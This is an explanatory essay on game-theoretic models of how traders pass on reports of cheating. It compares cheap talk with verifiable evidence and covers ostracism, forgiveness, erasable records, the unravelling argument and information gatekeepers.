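# Cheap Talk and Verifiable Evidence in Traders' Reports of Cheating

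## How traders deter cheating by passing on reports

Community enforcement can keep trade honest without courts. A trader who cheats one partner also loses business with others who hear about it. Online marketplaces such as eBay rely on this, since buyers and sellers may live thousands of miles apart and deal with each other only once. As Wolitzky notes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), a survey of the game theory on the subject, the law steps in only when the misconduct is flagrant, so the deterrent for a careless seller is a bad rating that future buyers will read. Lenders who share borrowers' histories also rely on community enforcement, as medieval merchants did.

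However, the traders who pass on reports have interests of their own. They may prefer to say nothing about losing money to a cheat, or see an advantage in claiming to have been cheated when they weren't. Economists disagree about whether traders have more reason to report honestly when they can back up a report with proof than when they can only make a bare claim, mostly because they start from different assumptions about who can gain by cheating and what outsiders can see.

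### Ann, Bob and Carol

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller 2016) opens with an example in which Ann trades with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Ann. Each pair meets at random times. At each meeting, both partners decide how much effort to put in for the other's benefit, where "effort" can stand for the quality of goods, the size of a payment or anything else that one side provides at its own expense. The two partners see everything that happens between them, but the third trader sees none of it, not even that they met.

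Suppose Ann accepts Bob's effort and gives nothing back. If Bob refuses to deal with her again but nobody else punishes her, the traders are using bilateral enforcement. If Carol hears about it and also stops dealing with Ann, they are using multilateral enforcement, in which traders whom Ann never cheated also punish her. The most important form in what follows is permanent ostracism, in which everyone who learns that a trader has cheated stops dealing with that trader for good but keeps dealing with the innocent. Under temporary ostracism, they forgive the cheat after a set period.

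A second partner helps keep Ann honest when trades come one at a time, because she can then cheat only Bob today while risking her future trade with both Bob and Carol. This requires the news to reach Carol, since otherwise Ann loses only Bob. If Ann instead met Bob and Carol at the same moment, for identical trades, and everyone could see everything, she could cheat both at once. Her gain would double along with her loss, so the second partner would add nothing to her reasons for honesty. Wolitzky traces this point to work on firms that collude in several markets at once.

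### Temptation, stakes and patience

Ann's temptation is what economists call moral hazard, because she can gain at once by failing to do her part and her partner cannot compel her to do it. Between Ann and Bob the moral hazard is two-sided, since both choose their effort at the same time and either could gain at once by cheating. (This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating.) In many trades, the moral hazard is one-sided. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, consider a buyer who must pay before the seller decides how much to deliver. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, because the seller can respond to underpayment by withholding the goods, which leaves the buyer nothing to gain from it.

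The stakes are the size of a trade. Larger stakes bring larger gains to both sides, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains. For example, a seller whose costs climb steeply with each extra unit of quality saves much more by skimping on a big order than on a small one. In the models, the traders choose the stakes themselves, so one can compare two ways of policing trade by how large the stakes can get before somebody prefers to cheat.

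The value of future trade limits the temptation to cheat, and that value depends on how patient traders are. Traders discount the future at a rate r, so a payoff received after a time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same payoff today. The rate can also reflect the chance that the relationship ends. Each pair meets λ times per unit of time on average. If every meeting is worth a to Ann, her future trade with one partner gives her an average of λa per unit of time, which is worth λa/r today.

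In an equilibrium, every trader has a plan of behaviour, and no trader could do better by departing from their own plan while the others keep to theirs. Following the plan must also be each trader's best choice after someone has cheated. Bob's threat to stop dealing with Ann deters her only if he would want to stop once she had cheated him. Likewise, if Bob's plan is to tell Carol the truth, then telling the truth must be his best choice when he meets her.

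### How much a second partner is worth

In the 2016 example, effort a costs the trader who makes it a² and gives the partner a + a². When both partners make the effort, each ends up with a. A trader who shirks while the partner works gets a + a², so the immediate gain from cheating is a². The victim is left with a net loss of a².

Under bilateral enforcement Ann compares cheating Bob today with working today and keeping him as a partner:

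a + a² ≤ a + λa/r

The left side is what she gets by cheating, and the right side is what she gets by working now and in all later meetings with Bob. Subtracting a from both sides leaves a² ≤ λa/r, so the highest effort the pair can sustain is a = λ/r. At any higher effort, she would gain more by cheating than the future relationship is worth to her.

Ali and Miller then imagine that traders have no choice about what they reveal. Whenever two of them meet, each must disclose every past dealing in full. This applies to the guilty as well as to their victims, so Ann cannot save herself by reaching Carol before Bob does; she would have to confess. Cheating Bob now costs her both partners, and the condition becomes:

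a + a² ≤ a + 2λa/r

With forced disclosure, the highest effort is a = 2λ/r, twice the bilateral level. If a pair meets on average once in ten years and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, then λ = r, so bilateral enforcement supports an effort of 1 and forced disclosure an effort of 2.

| Effort | Payoff from an honest meeting | Payoff from cheating | Immediate gain from cheating | Future with one partner | Future with both partners |
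|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

At an effort of 2, Ann gains 4 by cheating Bob. If she would lose only Bob as a partner, she gives up 2, so she is better off cheating. If she would also lose Carol, she gives up 4, which is just enough to deter her. By the same reasoning, with n partners all certain to find out, the ceiling on effort is nλ/r.

In the forced-disclosure arrangement, once Bob and Carol have shunned Ann, each has only the other left to lose, so the effort they can sustain between themselves falls from 2 to 1. Losing Ann as a partner therefore makes Bob less trustworthy to Carol, even though he did nothing wrong. This can give a victim a motive to keep quiet.

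Gossip would matter little if traders were extremely patient. As r falls towards zero, λ/r grows without limit, and Ann and Bob could support trades of any size without Carol's help. Gossip is useful when patience is limited or when any given pair meets rarely, as is usually the case for a merchant with many customers. That is why Ali and Miller hold r fixed and ask how much trade each arrangement supports, whereas much of the theory of repeated games concerns the limit of perfect patience.

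With λ = r, the traders achieve an effort of 1 in the benchmark where nobody passes on any news, and 2 in the benchmark where everybody must pass on all of it. When Bob chooses what to tell Carol, how far above 1 they can get depends on what he can say and what he wants her to believe.

### What Bob can say

Bob can mislead Carol by concealment, where he doesn't mention that Ann cheated him, or by fabrication, where he says that she cheated him though she dealt fairly. He could also give Ann a false good reference. Which of these he can do depends on the kind of message he can send. Economists have mostly studied two extreme kinds, and Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces the study of both to the early 1980s.

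Cheap talk restricts traders' reports less than verifiable evidence does. Its messages can say anything, cannot be checked, and have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. In Ali and Miller's 2022 model, a message is a list of traders whom the speaker declares guilty, and the speaker may send any list, whatever really happened. The speaker can therefore conceal real cheating or make false accusations.

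Cheap talk can be believable when the speaker wants the listener to know the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm with two jobs to fill, one demanding and one undemanding, and an applicant named Sally who knows her own ability. Suppose Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and miserable in the hard job if it is low. She then wants the firm to know her ability, so it can simply ask her and act on the answer. Now suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and that nobody can easily tell how well she is doing it. Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she will claim high ability in either case, and the firm learns nothing from her claim. Even in the first case there is a second equilibrium, in which the firm ignores Sally and she has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome absurd when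 people share a language and have no motive to lie, but the definition of equilibrium alone does not rule it out.

How much Carol should trust Bob's accusation likewise depends on his interests. If he and Ann sell competing goods, he might want Carol to shun Ann whether or not Ann is a cheat, so Carol should discount what he tells her. She has much less reason to doubt him if her opinion of Ann doesn't affect anything he cares about.

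Verifiable evidence, also called hard evidence, is proof that a trader can show or withhold but cannot forge. In the 2016 model, a trader's message can be any selection of the dealings they took part in or have been shown by others. Bob may show Carol all, some or none of these, but he cannot invent a dealing or alter one. Most of the disagreement over the value of proof comes from this distinction between fabrication, which evidence rules out, and concealment, which it allows.

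Bob can prove to Carol that Ann cheated him, but he cannot prove that nobody did, because he may have dealings that he hasn't shown her. Some theorists assume a more powerful kind of evidence. The *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on evidence in games, start from the case in which a speaker can prove any true fact, including that he has nothing more to tell. Traders who meet in private can rarely prove that. So when Bob shows Carol nothing against Ann, Carol cannot tell whether Ann has treated him honestly or he is withholding evidence that she cheated.

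Real reports usually fall between the two extremes, in that people can lie but have reasons not to. Kartik's examples are the risk of an audit, the work of doctoring accounts, and a dislike of lying that experimenters have observed even when lying carries no penalty. The extremes are still useful because they separate the effect of making lies impossible from the effect of making silence impossible.

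### Why earlier models left out the motive to report

For a long time, theories of community enforcement left out Bob's decision. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that people who keep changing partners can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each of them carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with their conduct. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, describes how this works. An outside clearinghouse notices every deviation and gives the offender a publicly visible number, which is the number of periods for which others should punish them. Anyone who then meets the offender and fails to punish them also receives a number. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite made a similar assumption in 1995, and Greif, in his account of the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who employed agents overseas,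 also assumed that merchants shared what they knew.

Later theorists asked how much a label has to contain. Wolitzky's survey calls this label a record, meaning the stored information about a trader that future partners can see. A record of only a trader's own actions can be misleading, because a trader who refused to cooperate may have been cheating an honest partner or punishing a dishonest one. If the record also includes what the partner did in the same meeting, sufficiently patient traders can sustain cooperation even in an infinite population of strangers. But in these models too, a fixed rule updates the record, so no trader has to decide whether to file a report.

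Kandori wrote in his conclusion that how such information would actually travel was "perhaps the most important question which is unanswered by the present paper". Other researchers modeled gossip and worked out how its speed and reach affect cooperation, but they still assumed that people would pass on what they knew. If reports spread automatically, permanent ostracism supports more cooperation than any milder penalty, so theorists who made this assumption had little reason to study forgiveness.

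When traders can choose whether to report, Ali and Miller's results support three answers about whether proof helps, each under different conditions. Proof does not help when a victim would rather keep quiet, because the victim can withhold it. It does help when others can tell that something is missing. If Carol knows that Ann and Bob met, for example, she can assume the worst when Bob doesn't show what happened. Claims without proof are enough when the speaker gains nothing by lying, as with a buyer who always pays first and gets the same treatment in later trades whatever they say about a seller.

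## First view: proof does not help, because victims can keep silent

Suppose Ann cheats Bob, Bob can prove it, and everyone who sees the proof will shun Ann for good. Ali and Miller proved in 2016 that such permanent ostracism supports no more trade than bilateral enforcement. If the traders attempt larger trades than bilateral enforcement can support, Bob does better by hiding his proof from another trader, Carol, and cheating her.

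### Bob's choice

Imagine for a moment that Bob always tells. If Ann cheats him, she gives up nearly all her future trade, though she may still meet Carol before Bob does, keep quiet about what happened, and cheat her too. Ann therefore stays honest at effort a only if:

(a + a²) + (a + a²) × λ/(r + 2λ) ≤ a + 2λa/r

The second term on the left is Ann's expected gain from cheating Carol later. The fraction λ/(r + 2λ) reduces it because the gain lies in the future and because she loses the chance once Carol has met either of them. When λ = r, the fraction is one third and the highest effort that satisfies the condition is 1.25. This is below the 2 that forced disclosure supports but a quarter above the bilateral level of 1.

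Suppose the traders aim for 1.25, Ann cheats Bob anyway, and Bob then meets Carol. Carol speaks first and shows no evidence against Ann, so Bob knows Carol suspects nothing.

If Bob shows Carol his proof, they both shun Ann and fall back to an effort of 1. Bob gets 1 from today's trade and expects another 1 from future trade with Carol, for a total of 2.

If Bob hides the proof, Carol puts in an effort of 1.25 and expects the same from him. He gives nothing back and collects 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81. Carol will never deal with him again, and he has already stopped dealing with Ann, but he still comes out ahead.

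With λ = r, Bob tells Carol the truth only if a + a² ≤ 2, which fails whenever effort a is above 1. The traders can therefore rely on his report only at stakes they could have supported without it. Ann can work this out, so the prospect of losing Carol no longer restrains her.

Bob keeps silent because he no longer has any future trade with Ann to lose, and he would rather Carol didn't find that out. Permanent ostracism has destroyed that trade, which Ali and Miller call "social collateral". Bob doesn't object to Carol punishing Ann, and he isn't afraid that Ann will retaliate.

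### The general proof

The same reasoning works for any number of traders. Suppose that in a permanent ostracism equilibrium, after some course of events, Bob and Carol would trade at stakes above the bilateral level. Now suppose also that, since the last dealing that either of them knows about, every trader except Carol has met Bob and cheated him. Carol cannot know this because meetings are private. She speaks first and shows Bob all the evidence she has.

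Under the plan, Bob should also show everything. If he does, he and Carol shun everyone else and can sustain at most the bilateral stakes with each other. He can instead show only what he would have shown if none of the cheating had happened. Carol then agrees to the higher stakes, and he cheats her. At the bilateral stakes, the gain from cheating exactly equals the value of staying honest, so at higher stakes the gain exceeds that value. Bob therefore departs from the plan, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

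The proof holds however unlikely such a run of betrayals is, because in equilibrium honest reporting must be Bob's best choice whatever has happened. This is a strong requirement in a community of a hundred traders, where 98 people would have to cheat Bob before Carol was all he had left. Ali and Miller's definition of permanent ostracism includes it, as innocent traders must reveal everything to one another in every case. The theorem therefore does not rule out a looser arrangement in which victims report the first few cheats and go quiet only when they are running out of partners. With three traders that arrangement is impossible, because a single betrayal leaves Bob with only Carol.

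Ali and Miller gave Bob verifiable evidence partly to strengthen their negative result. Bob can deceive Carol just by leaving something out. Cheap talk would give him other ways to deceive her as well, so a plan that fails when he can only conceal evidence also fails under cheap talk. They also wanted to set aside disputes in which the victim and the cheat contradict each other. Those disputes make sense only if the two want outsiders to believe different things, but here Ann and Bob would both like Carol to believe that all is well.

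In their 2022 paper, Ali and Miller extend the result to a market where buyers trade only with sellers, but buyers also meet other buyers, and sellers other sellers, just to talk. The moral hazard is two-sided, as it is between Ann and Bob. Under bilateral enforcement with λ = r, a buyer will honestly pay at most half of what the goods are worth to them, and a seller will honestly spend at most half of the price on producing them. Trade can therefore grow only until the cost of the goods reaches a quarter of their value to the buyer. Permanent ostracism cannot support more trade than this, even with verifiable evidence, though this result fails when one side moves first. Ali and Miller connect the result to the old question "who will guard the guardians?", since the traders who report on cheats need a reason to stay honest themselves.

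### Rewards, more talk and slower clocks

Carol could fix this by rewarding Bob for his information. In the three-trader example, she would have to add about 0.81 to the 2 that he gets by telling. That is less than the 2 that honest dealings with him are worth to her at that point. Ali and Miller accept that such payments would let traders cooperate above the bilateral stakes. The strict form of their theorem rules the payments out by assuming that innocent partners go on sharing the gains equally after a report.

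Rewards are also limited. Once Carol knows about Ann, only her future trade with Bob makes her keep a promise to pay him, so the reward can't exceed what that trade is worth to her. In the online appendix, Ali and Miller prove a bound for a wide class of games. If partners are in symmetric positions and behave symmetrically as long as nobody cheats, no trader can earn more from a partner than in the bilateral arrangement that most favours that trader. This bound is looser than the original theorem. An arrangement that favours Bob leaves Carol with less, but the bound does not rule out permanent ostracism giving each of them as much as their own favourite arrangement would. Ali and Miller do not know whether any form of temporary ostracism can exceed the looser bound. Of the repairs they consider, rewards most weaken the claim that victims' proof is useless.

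Extra opportunities to talk do much less, because Bob already has enough chances to tell Carol. One exception is a system in which Ann and Bob must both make public announcements simultaneously, right after they trade. If each expects the other to reveal that Ann cheated, neither loses anything by revealing it too. In principle, this supports as much cooperation as if everyone had watched the trade. But both would prefer that neither said anything, so they both keep quiet if revealing evidence leaves the person revealing it even slightly worse off, or if one of them speaks before the other.

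A similar loophole arises if Bob and Carol speak at the same time when they meet. Bob might think that Ann has probably cheated Carol too, and that Carol will cut their trade to almost nothing if only one of them reports it. He would then report Ann to avoid being the only one who stays silent. Ali and Miller close this loophole with two assumptions. Innocent partners never trade below the bilateral stakes, and a trader whom all partners but one have just cheated must allow some chance that the remaining partner has heard nothing. The second assumption seems hard to object to because meetings are private.

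If meetings can happen at any instant, Ann could have cheated Bob after the latest honest dealing he shows Carol. If time is instead divided into periods with at most one meeting in each, an honest dealing in the previous period rules this out. In an example from the appendix, two partners trade above the bilateral stakes only if one of them can show an honest dealing with the third trader in the period just before. If Ann cheated Bob in that period, he has no such dealing to show. Carol will offer only the bilateral stakes whether he speaks or not, so he loses nothing by telling her. This arrangement beats bilateral enforcement, but only at meetings in the period right after another meeting. As the periods get shorter, such meetings become so rare that the advantage vanishes.

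### Why forgiveness helps

Ali and Miller propose forgiveness as the remedy. If Bob knows that Ann will eventually return to good standing, the prospect of trading with her again restores his reason to treat Carol honestly. If he hides what Ann did and cheats Carol, he becomes guilty himself and has to wait for his own forgiveness. But a shorter punishment deters Ann less.

In their construction, each trader has a clock that rings at random times, at an average rate μ, and everyone hears it. When Ann's clock rings, the others treat her as innocent again. With n traders in all, Ali and Miller prove that some arrangement of this kind beats permanent ostracism whenever

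r < 2λ(n − 3)

so traders must be patient, meet often, or belong to a large enough community.

The condition comes from the hardest case, where only Bob and Carol are still innocent. At the bilateral stakes and with no forgiveness, Bob is exactly indifferent between honesty and cheating. Now let the clocks start ringing very slowly. After rescaling, the change in Bob's incentive to stay honest has the same sign as:

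(n − 2) − 1 − (n − 2) × r/(r + 2λ)

The first term is the trade that an honest Bob can expect with the n − 2 guilty traders once they return. The 1 is subtracted because the others would forgive Bob too, so he would lose less by cheating Carol. The last term is subtracted because a guilty Bob could also cheat some of the returning traders before they heard about him. Requiring the total to be positive gives the condition above. With λ = r, the total is −1/3 for three traders and +1/3 for four, so the condition fails for Ann, Bob and Carol but would hold if there were a fourth trader.

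The clocks have to be independent. If a single bell cleared everyone at once, Bob would start afresh at the same moment as Ann whether or not he had cheated Carol, so he could not lose Ann's return by cheating. Ali and Miller show that a shared bell then has the same effect as extra impatience, raising the discount rate from r to r + μ. It is therefore best never to ring it, which makes ostracism permanent again.

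After cheating Bob, Ann might also behave well towards some of the others to slow the spread of the news. Ali and Miller prevent this by letting only her first victim spread it. Dealing honestly with anyone else would not delay the news, so she cheats everyone she can until her clock rings. Bob has no reason to keep silent, because innocent partners trade at the same stakes whatever he reports. Under permanent ostracism, by contrast, his report lowered the stakes from 1.25 to 1.

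This is also the only point in the construction where anyone needs proof. After cheating a later victim, Ann shows that victim evidence that she had already cheated somebody else, so that the later victim keeps silent. If she could make up an earlier victim, she would do so when she cheated Bob, and Bob would keep silent too, wrongly expecting the invented victim to spread the news. So even in the remedy, proof serves to stop the cheat from inventing a story that would silence the victim, not to back up the victim's accusation.

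The gains from this scheme can be very small. For four traders, with each pair meeting once per unit of time on average, Ali and Miller find that the best forgiveness rate never exceeds about 0.05, so an offender waits at least 20 units of time on average to be forgiven. With λ = r, their inequalities allow an effort less than 1 percent above the bilateral level of 1, whereas forced disclosure would support 3. For ten traders, the same inequalities give about 1.3, against 9 with forced disclosure. Forgiveness therefore restores the motive to report but does not recover most of the effort lost when traders can choose what to reveal.

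A second construction, for three traders, does better with a harsher kind of forgiveness. Ann must earn her way back by working for an innocent partner who gives her nothing in return. The burden of this work exactly cancels her gain from readmission, so the prospect of forgiveness doesn't make cheating more attractive. Innocent partners gain from the work, which gives Bob another reason to stay in good standing. Ann's own condition determines how much effort the scheme supports, so the level is the full 1.25 when λ = r. Ali and Miller did not manage to extend the scheme to four or more traders, because it relies on the traders knowing what the others know about who is guilty.

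Field studies give some support to the general idea. Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, Robert Ellickson's on how neighbours settle disputes and Avner Greif's on medieval trade all describe communities that forgive offenders. This forgiveness was hard to explain with models in which reporting is automatic. But it could have other explanations. For example, a community that sometimes punishes people by mistake also has reason to let those it has punished back in.

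### When traders can erase their own bad signals

Bob conceals someone else's misconduct, but traders can also conceal their own, as when a restaurant pays a customer to take down a bad review. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies what happens when every trader can do this. The population is so large that nobody meets the same partner twice, and in every period some traders leave for good and newcomers replace them. Each trader has a record of signals about their own past conduct. In the main case, traders can delete any of the signals but cannot forge new ones, so the record is verifiable evidence. Partners see the record but not how long its owner has been trading.

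Pei proves that when traders live long enough, rewarding those with long lists of good signals fails to give traders enough reason to be honest, even though a trader can only collect a long list by behaving well many times.

Let V be the value to a trader of having their current record, measured as a discounted average payoff per period. The trader can always cheat today, delete the resulting signal and start tomorrow with the same record, so V never falls. Honesty costs at least some amount c today. If δ is the weight that the trader puts on the next period relative to this one, honesty is worthwhile only if it raises the expected value of the record by at least

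c(1 − δ)/δ

The rises cannot go on forever, because no record can be worth more than the best payoff in the game. Dividing the largest possible total rise by the smallest useful step gives a limit on honesty over a whole lifetime:

expected number of honest periods ≤ (highest payoff − lowest guaranteed payoff)/c × δ/(1 − δ)

For example, suppose two honest traders earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheaters earn nothing. A trader can then guarantee 0 and earn at most 2, and in any period earns 1 less by being honest than by cheating. If patience alone gives the next period a weight of 0.9, the limit is about 18 honest periods. For someone who expects to trade for 1,000 periods, this is less than 2 percent of a career. Extra years don't raise the limit, because the trader spends them exploiting a record that is already about as good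 as it can get.

In most repeated games, a longer future strengthens the motive to cooperate. Here, traders with very short lives have too little future to motivate cooperation, and traders with very long lives almost never cooperate, so cooperation is possible only in between. The argument assumes that lifespans grow faster than traders become patient, so it would not apply to perfectly patient traders with limited lives. Even so, Pei's formulas cap average cooperation below 100 percent for every combination of patience and lifespan, and in the example above the cap is about 86 percent.

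Whether traders with middling lifespans cooperate depends on how a partner's conduct affects what a trader gives up by being honest. Actions are complements if the trader gives up less when the partner is honest too, and substitutes if the trader gives up less when the partner cheats, as can happen when one person's effort makes the other's less necessary. Complements made cooperation easier in earlier models where nobody could alter a record, but they make it harder when records can be erased.

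A trader with the best possible record has nothing left to gain from honesty, and so always cheats. The best record is worth having only if others treat its owner better than they treat people with worse records, so they would have to be more honest with a known cheat than with anyone else. If actions are complements, a trader gives up the most by being honest with a known cheat, so nobody will do this. The best record then brings no advantage and nobody tries to earn it. Pei concludes that cooperation disappears completely in every equilibrium that would survive small private differences in the traders' payoffs.

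With substitutes, traders give up the least by being honest with a known cheat, and some cooperation survives. Pei's example divides traders into juniors, who have no good signal on their records, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors cheat everybody. Juniors are always honest with seniors and sometimes honest with each other, because one good signal will make them seniors, who can cheat for the rest of their careers. This cooperation breaks down if traders live too long, because seniors then meet mostly other seniors and gain nothing from them.

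Ordinary commerce is probably closer to the case of complements. In an earlier version of the paper, Pei (2024) considers sellers who choose between good and bad products and buyers who choose between large and small orders. Buyers have more reason to place a large order when the product is good. If sellers can erase their signals and buyers' records don't depend on what sellers do, sellers never supply good products in any equilibrium that passes the same robustness test.

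The 2025 version also covers the opposite case, in which traders can add signals to their records but cannot remove any. If every act of cheating leaves an unmistakable mark, adding flattering signals does no harm. Pei notes that full cooperation is then an equilibrium, in which each trader stays honest as long as neither partner's record contains a mark for cheating. Erasing signals is harmful even when they are perfectly accurate, so preventing concealment matters much more than preventing fabrication when signals are accurate. When signals are noisy, adding them is as destructive as erasing them for long-lived traders. A record's value can then only fall, since a trader could have added tomorrow's signals today, and undeserved bad marks lower the value of honest traders' records.

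Pei's conclusions are bleaker than Ali and Miller's largely because Pei's traders are strangers, with no relationship to fall back on if gossip fails. Ann and Bob meet repeatedly, so they can still fall back on bilateral enforcement and an effort of 1. A platform could help by wiping records at random, which turns seniors back into juniors and in effect shortens their lives, but the cap on average cooperation would still apply.

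Both models also depend on concealment leaving no trace. Pei's traders can keep the same record only because a deleted signal looks the same as a deal that never took place. If records showed dates, or counted the deals that produced no review, a trader who kept deleting signals would look suspicious. Similarly, Bob can fool Carol only because she doesn't know that he has met Ann.

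## Second view: proof helps when others can see that something is withheld

If Carol knew that Bob had dealt with Ann last week, she could ask him to show her what happened. A trader would gladly show a fair dealing, so a refusal would suggest that Bob was hiding something. Economists call the general form of this argument unravelling. People who can prove the facts end up disclosing all of them, because listeners assume the worst when someone stays silent. When unravelling works, a victim no longer gains by keeping quiet, and proof that was useless when meetings were private becomes useful.

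### A box of apples

The argument comes from work on how much salespeople reveal about their goods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may reveal as little as they like but may not lie, since a buyer can count them afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee.

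Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers at first treat an unlabelled box as average, so they pay for 50 apples. Any seller with more than 50 earns more by stating the number. The remaining unlabelled boxes then hold between 0 and 50 apples, so buyers will pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now have a reason to state their numbers too, which lowers the average among the rest to 12.5. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Vague labels don't help the seller either. Buyers will take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven.

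The seller in Grossman's model has no competitors and will never see the buyer again, so concealment should be most likely here. If even this seller discloses everything, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and chooses which to show. No salesman will settle for a report that makes the product look worse than it is, because he can always show everything. Buyers who understand how salesmen behave are right on average, so if no product looks worse than it is, none can look better either. Every report must therefore reveal all that matters to the buyer.

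Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A merchant who offers three references should likewise expect people to assume that any others would be no better than the worst of the three.

These results depend on the buyer knowing how much there is to disclose. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the main model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests studying a case where the buyer can't check how many pieces of data the salesman has.

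### Speakers who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that shareholders may not know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news then says nothing, and shareholders can't treat the silence as proof of the worst because a manager with no news would also be silent.

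The apples show how much difference this makes. Suppose only a share q of sellers have counted their apples, and buyers can't tell which ones. An unlabelled box may now come from a seller who never counted, and such boxes hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who have counted will keep quiet below some cut-off c, where c is also what buyers expect to find in an unlabelled box:

c = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (c/100) × (c/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (c/100)]

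The top line adds up the apples in boxes from sellers who never counted and sellers who are hiding a low number. The bottom line is the share of all boxes that have no label. If everyone has counted, c is 0 and unravelling is complete. If half have counted, c is about 41, so a seller with 10 apples can sell the box as if it held 41. If nine in ten have counted, c is still about 24.

Bob can hide things more easily than these sellers can. Suppose he shows Carol his honest dealings with Ann up to March and nothing since. He may be hiding a later dealing, or he and Ann may not have met again. If they meet once a year on average, there is about a 61 percent chance that they don't meet in a given six months, so the gap proves very little. Buyers at least know that some boxes are nearly empty, and they pay less for an unlabelled box than for an average one. In Ali and Miller's equilibrium, Carol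 doesn't expect Ann to cheat anybody, so she attributes even a long gap to chance and trusts Bob as much as before. The same difficulty arises with the erasable records that Pei studies.

### Making meetings public

Ali and Miller accept that their negative result reverses if everyone can see when each pair meets. Bob can still choose what to show, but Carol now knows that he has something to show. If he protects Ann by showing nothing from their meeting, Carol can assume the worst about him, which is that he was the one who cheated.

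In the example with λ = r and an effort of 1.25, Bob got 2 by telling Carol the truth and about 2.81 by hiding his proof and cheating her. He could get the 2.81 only because Carol made an effort for him. If she makes none for a trader who is holding something back, hiding the proof brings him nothing, so he prefers to tell her the truth. Ann also does worse, because she can no longer reach Carol first and pretend that nothing has happened. The traders are then in the same position as under forced disclosure, and permanent ostracism can support an effort of 2.

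Most traders can't watch each other's meetings, but they could publicly record when they meet. Ali and Miller describe an anonymous referee's suggestion that two partners sign and time-stamp a document saying they intend to deal, and send it to a public repository before they start. Carol can then look up the meeting and expect an account of it.

It matters that the partners sign before the deal, when neither has anything to hide. They also have a reason to sign. Without a record of their meeting, Ann could cheat Bob without losing Carol, so Bob should trust her only at the bilateral stakes. The repository doesn't need to record how the deal went, which would make it cheap to run. It would probably have to record cancellations, though, since otherwise a deal that fell through would look like one the partners were covering up.

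This scheme fails if the meeting is the only thing that traders can prove. Carol can then demand an account from Ann and Bob but can't check it. Ann wants Carol to believe that both partners did their part, and so does Bob, who wants to cheat Carol at the higher stakes. Both will therefore say that all went well. For example, a harbour register might show that Ann's ship brought a cargo to Bob, but Carol would need something like an inspector's certificate to learn that half of the cargo was rotten.

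Dates on the evidence can also matter. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies a speaker who obtains evidence over time, and compares dated evidence with undated evidence. In some equilibria without timestamps, the speaker withholds bad evidence for an arbitrarily long time and later releases it in intermittent bursts. Even so, the listener is no more pessimistic about silence than with timestamps. For traders, this suggests that a public list of meetings would work better if each piece of proof also had to carry a date, so that a victim who reported late could not pretend to have reported at once.

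Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, analyses an arrangement that resembles the repository. A public custodian holds a sealed record, and everyone knows that the record exists, who holds it, and when the holder reviews whether to pass it on or disclose it. Each time the holder keeps the record sealed, outsiders can rule out any contents that would have led to its release. Without known review dates, they couldn't tell whether the holder had decided to keep the record sealed or hadn't considered the question.

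### Asking both partners

Carol might try to do without a register of meetings by questioning Ann as well as Bob. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, note that two informants with identical information can be enough for full disclosure even if they can only talk. With verifiable evidence, one informant with the right preferences is enough, as in Grossman's example, and more informants generally help.

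Ann and Bob have identical information about their own deal, but Ali and Miller find that questioning them at the same time has the same weakness as simultaneous public announcements, because each will reveal the cheating only if the other does.

Hu and Sobel conclude that a listener never does better by consulting informants one after another than by consulting them all at once, though the listener can do equally well. In Ann and Bob's case the listener does worse, because whoever speaks first can say that the deal went well, and the other will be happy to confirm it.

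### When news has to pass through a middleman

In all these cases, Bob could talk to Carol himself. The problem is harder if the victim can't reach the other traders directly. Suppose Ann deals with Bob and Bob deals with Carol, but Ann and Carol never meet. Bob is now the one tempted to cheat. Ann and Carol would like to keep him honest by both punishing him if he cheats either of them, but any message from Ann to Carol has to go through Bob.

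Wolitzky (2015), in *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, calls traders in Bob's position "information gatekeepers" and asks what kind of communication can bypass them. The 2013 version of the paper gives the conditions under which Bob's position matters, and the following numbers satisfy them. Each pair trades once per period, and an honest trade earns each partner 1. A pair that stops cooperating earns nothing. Traders value each period half as much as the one before, so future trade with one partner is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which totals 1. Bob gains an extra 1.4 today if he cheats Ann and an extra 0.4 if he cheats Carol.

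| Whom Bob cheats | Extra gain today | Future trade lost if only the victim punishes | Future trade lost if both punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Carol | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Both at once | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

If only Ann punishes him, Bob gains 1.4 by cheating her and loses 1, so he cheats. If Carol would punish him too, his best way to cheat is to cheat both at once, but he would gain 1.8 and lose 2, so he is better off staying honest. All three can therefore trade honestly if and only if Carol finds out what Bob does to Ann.

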